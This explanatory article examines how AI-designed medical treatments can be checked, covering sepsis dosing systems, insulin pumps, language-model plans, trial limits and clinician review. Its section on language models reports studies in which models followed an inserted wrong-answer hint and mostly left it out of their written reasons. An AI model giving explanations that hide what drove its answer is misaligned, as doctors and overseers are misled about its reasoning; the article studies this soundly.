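# Verifying AI-designed medical treatments that no human can fully audit

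## AI-designed treatments and why a single plan cannot be marked right or wrong

An AI-designed treatment is one for which a computer model, rather than a clinician alone, has chosen the drugs, doses, timing or even the composition of the medicine for a particular patient. Some of these systems only give advice, and others control a pump that delivers the drug. Many are trained on the records of thousands of earlier patients, and the result is often an *opaque system*, one whose route from input to output no person can fully follow. Hospitals and regulators therefore have to judge such a system by other means. Doctors can review its proposals, a second model can check them, researchers can test it on old records or in a clinical trial, engineers can prove properties of parts of it, and a hospital can monitor how its patients fare. How much these methods can establish depends on what is being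 examined and on a limit that also applies to treatments designed without computers.

### Four kinds of system

Researchers have long studied sequential dosing advice for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive care doctors treat the low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise it, and reconsider both doses as the patient's condition changes. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, introduced the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of both. It uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns from delayed rewards which sequences of actions tend to lead to good outcomes. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for running it in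 the background in four intensive care units, to confirm that the software works reliably in a live hospital.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) showed critical care physicians a more recent system. For each four-hour period, a neural network condenses the patient's demographics, other illnesses, charted observations, medications and earlier fluid and vasopressor decisions into a learned summary. The program finds the past patients with the closest summaries and uses their outcomes to estimate the risk of death in hospital under each of twelve possible plans. The plans form a grid, with fluid (added or removed) along one side and vasopressors along the other. The program recommends the plan with the lowest estimated risk.

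A closed-loop system acts immediately, without waiting for a doctor to approve each action. Insulet's Omnipod 5, an insulin pump for people with diabetes, receives a glucose reading from a wearable sensor every five minutes, predicts the level an hour ahead and raises, lowers or pauses the insulin within safety limits set by its makers. The wearer still enters doses for meals. The algorithm in a pump like this is usually a compact set of equations, much easier to follow than a large neural network. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and how irreversible an action is. By that standard, a pump needs more evidence than a system that only advises a doctor, however easy its equations are to follow.

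Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also draw up treatment plans. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes R-LLMC, a research system for sepsis. Its language model, trained to imitate clinicians, receives measurements such as the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and lactate as labelled text. It assigns a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose for the next four hours, and the program samples several candidates from that distribution. A separate numerical model, trained on how earlier patients' stays ended, ranks the candidates by estimated long-run outcome and picks one. Another language model then writes the rationale, which therefore plays no part in choosing the dose. Pei and colleagues designed the system this way because readers can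 easily mistake a justification that arrives with a recommendation for evidence of benefit.

Some medicines are made for a single patient. Intismeran autogene, an experimental cancer vaccine from Merck and Moderna, trains the immune system to attack a patient's own tumour. Gazouli, Bafaloukos and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized mRNA Vaccines in Melanoma*, describe how such a vaccine is made. A laboratory sequences the tumour and a blood sample, and software compares the two to find mutations that only the tumour has. The next step is to choose the neoantigens, or abnormal protein fragments, most likely to provoke an immune response. The manufacturer then makes messenger RNA that codes for them and encloses it in fat particles for injection. Holen (2023), in *Advancing the Fight Against Cancer through mRNA & AI*, wrote for Moderna that linked AI algorithms pick the targets, up to 34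 per patient. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Merck and Moderna's cancer vaccine is customized for each patient's tumor*, reports that the process takes about six weeks and that the companies plan to seek approval. Merck (2026) lists nine mid- and late-stage trials in skin, lung, bladder and kidney cancers.

### The plan and the policy

Someone might want to check two things in each of these systems. The *treatment plan* is the set of drugs, doses, procedures and timing that a system proposes for one patient, such as the vasopressor dose to give until the next decision or the 34 targets to include in a vial. The *treatment policy* is the rule, often a trained model, that turns a patient's data into a plan.

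A doctor's review checks a single plan, as do a second-opinion model (a separate AI model that reviews what a clinician or another model has proposed) and a run-time guard (a simple component that blocks or limits an output while the system operates). Their advantage is that they deal with an actual patient, about whom a nurse may know something that isn't in the record. Tests on past records, randomised trials and monitoring after launch assess policies, because each needs many patients to produce a figure. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system as modelled always meets a stated requirement, also assesses a policy, including every output it could give.

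*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) defines the target for the checks that need many patients. This target, the policy value, is the average outcome if every patient received whatever the policy picks for them. Gutman and colleagues concede that nobody can hope to estimate the true effect for every patient. They argue that a recommender can still be useful if following it would improve the average outcome over current practice, and that it may abstain where it is too uncertain. Pei and colleagues make a related point about sepsis, where each dose changes the situation for the next decision. The benefit is a property of the policy over the whole course of the illness, so a reviewer who looks at one four-hour step sees only part of it.

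Neither sort of check can replace the other. A policy with excellent average results can still produce a terrible plan for a patient with an unrecorded allergy, and no trial result would reveal it. A doctor can also approve a hundred sensible-looking plans without learning whether the policy saves lives.

### Three obstacles to an audit

The complaint that medical AI is a black box often combines problems that have different remedies. The most familiar problem is that the computation is opaque. In the sepsis system of Sivaraman and colleagues, a physician could in principle look up the past patients behind a recommendation, but the network treats those patients as similar because of learned numbers that have no clinical names. Better tools for looking inside networks, or a simpler model, might reduce this problem.

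Even with a simpler model, a doctor would have too many inputs to weigh. The sepsis data in *medR* (2026), a study of how to define rewards for such systems, include 46 features per patient and 25 possible actions. Even if the formula were perfectly legible, no one could balance 46 measurements at the bedside. Choosing among twelve options every four hours gives nearly three million possible sequences in a day. A doctor also cannot look up what happened to an identical patient, because, as Gutman and colleagues remark, each person's full combination of measurements is usually unique. More time, more reviewers and better summaries would all help a little.

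Nobody ever observes the *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, and none of these remedies changes that. Suppose a hospital replaces its neural network with a rule that has one input: if mean arterial pressure falls below 65, start a vasopressor, and otherwise give fluid. (The rule is invented, and no one should use it.) Everybody on the ward can understand it. A patient's pressure drops to 60, the nurse starts the vasopressor, and two days later the patient dies. Perhaps fluid would have saved her, and perhaps nothing would have, so understanding the rule doesn't tell us whether the plan was wrong. If she had lived, the case would be just as ambiguous, since she might have lived either way.

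The same is true of plans that doctors devise without a computer. Some strategies for treating sepsis are associated with lower mortality than others, as *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* points out, but the person deciding cannot necessarily know at the time which decision is better. Insulin comes closest to an exception, because someone wearing a pump can try one setting this week and another the next, but the weeks still differ in other ways, such as what the person eats.

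Researchers therefore estimate the missing outcome from other patients, but *confounding* can distort the estimate. Confounding occurs when something affects both which treatment a patient got and how the patient fared. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes how doctors frequently stop vasopressors because a dying patient has been moved to comfort care, but also stop them because a patient is recovering. The records don't label which reason applied.

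*Held-out outcomes* are the results of patients whose records researchers kept out of training and used only for testing. Sivaraman and colleagues tested a model on 6,928 patients after it had been trained on 21,065 others. This kind of test detects a model that has only memorised its training cases, but it doesn't detect confounding, because confounding affects the held-out records too.

A *surrogate outcome* is a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to the patient. The sepsis task in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards improvement in an organ-failure score, on the grounds that such a score suits step-by-step evaluation better than the final outcome alone. But a policy could improve the score without helping the patient. Zhao gives the example of length of stay, where rewarding shorter stays can favor sending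 people home too early.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose a trial has none of those problems. It randomly assigns millions of patients to treatment A or B, everyone takes the assigned treatment, nobody drops out, and the researchers record the outcome that matters. A succeeds in 60% of patients and B in 50% (the numbers are invented). How many patients would do well on A but not on B?

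Every patient belongs to one of four types. In the vocabulary of *On the Probability of Immunity* (2023), which compares treatment with no treatment, they are the immune, the doomed, the benefited and the harmed. Here that means patients who would do well on either treatment, on neither, only on A, or only on B. Out of every 100 patients, the trial fixes two sums:

- (well on either) + (well only on A) = 60
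- (well on either) + (well only on B) = 50

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes the patients who do well on either, so the "only A" group is exactly 10 larger than the "only B" group. The "only B" group cannot be smaller than zero, so "only A" is at least 10. Anyone who does well only on A would fail on B, and just 50 patients in 100 fail on B, so "only A" is at most 50. Since "only B" is 10 smaller than "only A", it lies between 0 and 40.

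Both extremes are possible, and so is everything between them. Each column below is a population that would produce the same trial result.

| Patients per 100 | Nobody needs B | In between | Nobody fails on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well on either | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Well only on A | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Well only on B | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Well on neither | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| **A succeeds** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
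| **B succeeds** | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A hospital that can give only one treatment to everyone should pick A in all three columns. No patient in the left-hand population does worse as a result, but for 40 patients in every 100 in the right-hand one, A fails when B would have worked. A bigger trial would not distinguish the two populations, since it would only measure the 60 and the 50 more precisely. According to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023), even a randomised trial cannot determine the share who benefit without strong assumptions that nobody can test, and people commonly misunderstand this.

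Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give the general formula. If A succeeds in a share *a* of patients and B in a share *b*, the share who do well only on A lies between *a* − *b* (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and 1 − *b*. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, show that if the treatment can never harm anybody, this range narrows to a single value, the average effect, which here would be exactly 10%. That assumption is a claim about biology and needs support from outside the trial.

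More information about patients also narrows the range. Suppose a blood marker splits the same population in half. Among patients with the marker, A succeeds in 90% and B in 20%. Among those without it, A succeeds in 30% and B in 80%. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%, but applying the formula to each half and averaging the results puts "only A" between 35% and 50%, instead of between 10% and 50%. Giving A to patients with the marker and B to the rest would succeed in 85% of cases, and a trial could confirm that figure.

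Of every hundred patients with the marker who receive A, ten do badly. Perhaps all ten would have done well on B, or perhaps none would have, and the data fit both possibilities equally well. So although the policy is plainly good, nobody can tell whether it gave any one of these patients the wrong drug.

Researchers disagree about whether doctors should care about these hidden shares. In an example from Mueller and Pearl, men and women get almost the same average benefit from a drug, about 28 percentage points, but the drug harms 21% of the men and none of the women. Mueller and Pearl calculate this by combining trial results with records of people who chose for themselves, and they want doctors to use the difference. Dawid and Senn disagree, arguing that a doctor needs only the expected result of each option for patients like the one being treated. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) also argues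 against using this kind of harm as a guide. This dispute over how to choose a treatment matters little for auditing a finished case, because even Mueller and Pearl's method gives only the share of a group that was harmed and does not identify which men the drug harmed.

Some plans are wrong beyond reasonable argument, and the same arithmetic explains why. If A succeeds in 90% of patients and B in 2%, then at most 2% could do well only on B, so a reviewer who rejects B will almost never be mistaken. A tenfold overdose is like B, as is a drug to which the patient has a known severe allergy. Judging a plan is harder when both options work for many patients, which is usually the case when choosing between slightly more fluid and slightly more vasopressor.

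## Explanation or track record as the ground for trust

Nobody can confirm a single treatment plan from its outcome, so a doctor who follows an opaque system needs some other reason to believe its advice. That reason could be an explanation of why the system chose this dose for this patient, or a track record of working well on earlier patients, whether or not anyone can say why it did. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a track record is enough by itself.

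### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that people who demand explanations from medical software are asking for something medicine itself often lacks. His examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and lithium, which they have prescribed as a mood stabilizer for more than half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the causes involved. Doctors seldom know that much, and London points out that their confident theories have hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more breast tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. London concludes that hospitals should use each system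 only for tasks on which tests have established its accuracy, and should not give up accuracy merely to get a simpler model.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a similar view, computational reliabilism, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They imagine dose-AI, a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their view, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if it comes from a process that is right most of the time. To find out whether dose-AI is such a process, people can compare its output with known solutions and experimental data, check that the results aren't an artefact of the model, look at past successes and failures, and consult experts.

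They also doubt that a second program could make the first one transparent. Suppose the second program draws a heat map or a decision tree to show how dose-AI reached its answer. The doctor now has to trust the drawing, and the program that made it may be just as hard to follow. This is a good argument against add-on explanations, but a much weaker one against a rule simple enough for a doctor to read directly.

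Durán and Jongsma do not think that an algorithm's reliability settles what doctors should do. If an algorithm reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found parts of the argument compelling but still saw reasons for fear, starting with this gap between justified belief and justified action.

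### What a doctor loses without reasons

The most common objection to unexplained advice concerns consent. If a system ranks treatments by how long patients survive, its first choice may be wrong for someone who would give up some months for less suffering. Durán and Jongsma reply that the fault lies in offering a single option, and that a black box could list several, with the risks of each. This mostly answers the objection, because a patient weighing chemotherapy needs to know what it is likely to do to her, and she can learn that from trials without anyone understanding how the network works. But if she asks why the system picked this regimen for her when her sister got a different one, her doctor can only cite the system's track record.

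Durán and Jongsma note that doctors are already responsible for their use of MRI scanners they couldn't fully explain. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because a radiologist still decides what matters in a scanner's image, while a recommended dose already includes a judgment about what matters.

The case for transparency is stronger when it comes to exceptions. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours one treatment while the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. If she can see that ethnicity was a factor, she can look up whether it matters. She may find a genetic risk she had overlooked and change her mind, or conclude that the model has made a rare mistake and keep to her plan. With a black box, she can only defer to the model or reject its recommendation. If the model is usually better than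 doctors, rejecting its recommendation is probably worse for the patient, but deferring means dropping her own judgement without learning what was wrong with it.

Lim and colleagues count this as one reason for transparency, to weigh against the extra accuracy that an opaque model might offer. They also discuss an example from earlier critics, in which a program recommends palliative care over chemotherapy and gives heavy weight to the fact that the patient plays badminton. The doctor can't use this explanation, even though it is accurate, because they can't tell whether badminton stands in for something medically relevant or is an accident of the training data.

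### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Every patient who takes a lithium tablet gets the same drug, so results from thousands of earlier patients are direct evidence about the next one. An individualised plan, such as a sequence of fluid and vasopressor doses based on one patient's measurements, may never have been used before. If so, nobody has tested that exact plan on patients with the same measurements, and any trust based on track record has to rest on the past results of the treatment policy that produced it.

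Relying on earlier patients' results is reasonable when the next patient resembles them and the treatment policy is the one researchers tested. An automated insulin pump is a good example. Many people can use the same algorithm, and the glucose sensor soon detects problems, so the wearer doesn't need to know why the pump cut the insulin overnight.

Relying on a treatment policy's overall track record is much less reasonable for a patient with a rare condition. In an invented example, a policy does well for 960 of 1,000 test patients, but for only two of the ten who have an unusual kidney disorder. The overall success rate is 96%, and it would be 96.8% without those ten patients, so their poor results barely change it.

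Looking at the ten patients separately helps only if the policy does badly on them. Even if all ten did well, the policy could still be failing about a quarter of such patients. With a true failure rate of 26%, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand by the same 5% standard takes about 3,000 similar patients without a failure, and there may not be that many patients with a rare disorder.

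Drug trials have trouble with rare patients too. But a doctor who gives lithium to an unusual patient knows what she is giving and is unsure only how the patient will respond. An opaque policy may also produce an unusual plan when the patient's measurements are unusual. The doctor can read the trial report and ask whether her patient resembles the people enrolled, as she would for lithium, but she can't tell which of the patient's features led to this dose.

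Software also changes in ways that an approved tablet does not. If the manufacturer retrains the model, the new version may give different plans to the same patients, so the old version's results may not apply to it. Moving the system to another hospital can matter as much. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, a cancer advice system whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

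*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) observes that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. They rely on the regulator's approval and other experts' scrutiny, and the paper suggests treating medical AI the same way. This policy is sensible as long as the evidence covers the current version of the AI and patients like the one being treated. Otherwise, the doctor would want an explanation, and it would have to reflect how the AI actually reached its output.

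### Explanations added afterwards

Babic and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system that people often confuse, interpretable models and "explainable" ones. An interpretable model, such as a short list of weights or a small decision tree, is simple enough for a doctor to read directly how it produces its answer. An "explainable" system keeps the black box and adds a second algorithm that learns from the black box's predictions instead of from patients' outcomes. The second algorithm looks for a simple function that gives similar answers, often only for inputs close to the case at hand. It might report that low blood pressure and high lactate mattered most.

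Such a *post hoc explanation* shows that a simple rule could have given nearly the same output, but not that the black box used that rule. The rule can't match the black box perfectly, since the black box would then be unnecessary, and it may match poorly for an unusual patient. A tiny change in the input can also produce a quite different explanation. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of having understood.

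Medical imaging allows a partial check of a model's explanations, because experts can mark where the disease is on an X-ray. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven ways of drawing heat maps over the regions that supposedly drove a model's finding. All seven located the disease significantly worse than human experts did.

An accurate explanation can still mislead. In a well-known case that London discusses, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk might recognize the reason at once, which is an argument for transparency. Someone else might conclude that asthma patients need less care, and the explanation would make that mistake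 look well founded.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist, is among the best-known critics of explanation methods. Her 2021 article with Oakden-Rayner and Beam has "false hope" in its title. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the warning that these methods can make a program seem to reason like a person when it may be relying on crude shortcuts. University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* reports the worry in its title, and experiments on doctors who receive wrong advice are directly relevant to it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of one of her talks, explanations are better suited to auditing systems for flaws and bias. That seems right, because an auditor with a thousand explanations may notice that a policy relies on something absurd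 and can then test the suspicion, whereas a doctor with one explanation has to act on it.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. For these, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even at some loss of accuracy. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, found the case against black boxes compelling for systems that act with no doctor involved, but did not extend that conclusion to all unexplained medical AI.

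### Language models that write out their reasons

Most of this debate predates language models that write out their reasoning, and some people think these models change it. Zohny argued this in 2025 in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, using the example of AMIE, a Google research system for medical conversations. AMIE lists the options it considered and links its recommendations to clinical guidelines. In a blinded study with simulated patients, reviewers found that its treatment recommendations followed guidelines 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care doctors. Human doctors often act on intuition they can't put into words, so in one sense AMIE offers more to inspect. Zohny adds that the written steps may be partly a justification composed after the fact.

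A model's reasons are *faithful* to the extent that they reflect what drove its answer. Researchers test this by changing something and seeing whether the answer and the reasons change with it. Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out the text quoted for one step at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

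That figure is less damning than it sounds. If a patient has two symptoms that each point to the same disease, removing either one should not change the diagnosis, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that their method gives a lower bound. They also report that removing a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, but GPT-5 had only about eight wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for every model.

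Their test with hints is harder to dismiss. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have found medical reasons for an answer that came from the added line. In a hospital, a mistaken diagnosis copied forward in the notes could have the same effect.

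Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models, mostly small open ones. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic". A small Llama model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of clinically meaningful edits like this one changed neither the answer nor the reasoning.

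This number alone proves little, because two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A good doctor might also ignore a detail that made no difference. But Xu and colleagues also damaged the written reasoning, by deleting steps or swapping decisive words, and accuracy barely changed when the models continued from there. Accuracy also didn't drop when the models gave no reasoning at all, so on these questions they evidently didn't need the text that a doctor would read.

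A correct answer also doesn't show that the reasons a model gives are the ones it used. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, on 150 medical licensing questions, explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than explanations for incorrect ones. A model could therefore have an excellent track record while its explanations remained poor evidence of how it works.

All of these are multiple-choice exam questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in clinical evaluation and notes that the test by Afolabi and colleagues has no counterpart yet for free text or for patients followed over time. Results might be better there. *The AI Black Box*, from Massachusetts General Hospital, distinguishes problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps from easier ones, where the explanation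 is only a learned habit and much less dependable. Planning a week of intensive care may be the harder kind of problem, but nobody has shown that it is. In some systems, the explanation plays no part in choosing the treatment. Pei and colleagues, for example, have a separate model write the rationale after the dose has been fixed.

Lim and colleagues compare a language model that justifies another model's decisions to a gifted rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend whatever she decides. The patient can't learn from him which decisions were good. Citations are more useful, because a doctor can open the guideline and see whether it supports the plan, however the plan was produced. Citations work best for ordinary treatment. When a system departs from the guidelines because it has found something in thousands of records that the guideline writers didn't know, there may be no page to cite,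 and the doctor has to ask instead how well the system's policy has done on patients like this one.

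## What doctors catch when they review a plan

Hospitals usually want a clinician to review each plan before anyone acts on it, and in some places the law requires this. The reviewer compares the plan with the patient's record and with guidelines, then accepts, edits or rejects it. How much this protects the patient depends largely on whether someone in the reviewer's position could see the mistake.

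### Visible and invisible errors

A pharmacist can spot ten times the usual dose, or two drugs that interact dangerously, while knowing very little about the patient. A missing drug is harder to notice because the reviewer has to think of it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a breast-screening experiment on omissions, in which ten British readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its designers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people find less when the software has flagged nothing.

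Doctors can compare a plan with the patient's record to catch contradictions, such as a drug to which the patient is allergic. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a health worker at a Nigerian clinic who proposed naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure, for a patient whose recorded blood pressure was already 163/107. A language model flagged the problem, but a careful human reader could have found it from the note. Doctors can also check the plan against guidelines to find departures from standard practice, although a departure may be what the hospital wanted from the AI.

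Doctors may not catch an error if they lack the facts that would reveal it. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues tested AMIE, Google's research system, on heart patients. One patient had two scans that gave different figures for how strongly the heart was pumping, and AMIE concluded that one of them must be wrong. Both were right, because the patient had received a treatment between the scans. AMIE didn't have the dates. A cardiologist found the explanation in the chart, but might well have agreed with AMIE if nobody had recorded the treatment there.

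The hardest errors for a reviewer to catch are choices that are plausible but worse than the alternative, such as slightly too much vasopressor and too little fluid. Such a plan contradicts nothing in the patient's record and probably nothing in the guidelines. A reviewer who would have chosen differently can only report a disagreement, which is weak evidence of an error if the hospital bought the system because it expected it to choose better than its doctors.

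Reviewers can also fail to use good advice. Sánchez discusses a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The doctors may have prompted GPT-4 badly or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

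### Reading the notes and seeing the patient

Abaluck and colleagues ran an unusually thorough test of review in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. The 21 community health workers in the study had three-year diplomas, and people with this training are sometimes the main providers of care in understaffed clinics. At each of 660 visits, a health worker saw the patient, wrote a plan, received comments on it from a language model and then wrote a revised plan. A physician examined the same patient independently, provided the actual care without relying on either plan, and later rated both plans without labels showing which one had had AI help.

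Until late February, a software fault caused the physicians always to see the unassisted plan first. The researchers therefore used blinded ratings only from the 491 visits after the repair, and they included about 450 of these visits in the analysis.

The health workers took the model's comments seriously. They changed the tests in 33% of their notes, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescribing in 54%. After 95% of visits they said that the model had helped them provide better care, and they reported an error by the model after only 0.5%. (Anyone who reported an error had to write an explanation, which may have discouraged them.)

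The physicians who had examined the patients were much less impressed. They found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was only about one percentage point lower, which could easily be chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%. Tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per hundred patients. In half of the cases, they expected both plans to do the same amount of harm.

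Three academic physicians who had never met the patients also read the notes for 59 of the visits, and two of them rated each case. They clearly preferred the plans revised with AI help. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 47% of the revised ones, and judged that 20% of the original plans and about 12% of the revised ones risked long-term harm. The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers had picked cases where the treating physician saw serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. The treating physicians' own ratings of the same patients showed no clear improvement, but those ratings are imprecise with so few patients.

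The academics and the treating physicians seem to have disagreed mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's comments led to more care for these patients, and the academics valued this more than the treating physicians did. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But a physician who had talked to the patient may have realised that she came about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The researchers had told the model that high blood pressure was a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. The study didn't track the patients' later health, so it can't show who was right.

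Laboratory results provide a partial check on both groups' views. The researchers tested eligible patients for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, whether or not a health worker had asked for the test. After reading the model's comments, the health workers requested 27 more anaemia tests, and one was positive. About 11% of the patients in that analysis had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. The comments did lead the health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but for all three conditions the revised plans were no better at matching treatment to the patients who needed it. These results are closer to the treating physicians' view than to the academics', but they don't cover blood pressure.

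Someone who reads only the notes can judge whether a plan is thorough and follows from them. AI comments tend to add things to a plan, which will often make it look better on paper, but whether an addition is worthwhile may depend on things that only someone in the room would know. This also matters for earlier studies of language models in working clinics, including one in Kenya, because they too relied on records to measure the quality of care.

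### How the health workers sorted the advice

The Nigerian health workers were also reviewers, because they had to decide which of the model's suggestions to follow. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient, despite instructions to be brief. The researchers used GPT-5 to compare each suggestion with the plan of the physician who saw the patient. By this measure, 53% of the suggestions would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

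The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Of those they followed, 58% were helpful, compared with the 53% they would have got by choosing at random. The averages that Abaluck and colleagues report also make it possible to work out how often the health workers followed each sort of suggestion:

| Subject of the suggestion | Followed, if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
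|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 24% | 23% |
| **All suggestions** | **37%** | **34%** |

They had some ability to recognise good suggestions about drugs and good advice for patients, but almost no ability to recognise good suggestions about tests. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard for comparison because the physician could also be wrong.

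Incomplete notes explain part of the problem. When the researchers reran the model with the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

Even a correct suggestion can lead to a bad edit. In one case, a health worker got a suggestion from the model to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker instead removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

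### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Fully trained doctors struggle with this too, not just people with a three-year diploma. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence or judgement. They first described it in aviation, and it appeared in medicine long before language models did. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, clinicians in one study accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the patient received unnecessary drugs as a result.

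In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 80% to 20%. These results show that experience reduces the effect of wrong suggestions but doesn't remove it. They don't predict how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI, no patient was at risk, and the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use.

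A more recent trial tested doctors who had learned about the weaknesses of AI. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the model's normal advice, and the others got advice into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

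The doctors with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment, and were 18 points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. The course wasn't enough to prevent this, but as Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone in the trial had taken it.

The trial also doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because the comparison group received good advice. Part of the 14-point difference may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of flawed advice. Other research suggests that flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below what participants achieved without any. Sánchez describes an experiment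 in which the same incorrect advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers wouldn't be any better at catching those that remain. A doctor who has just approved a hundred good plans may also read the next one less carefully.

### Cardiologists working with AMIE

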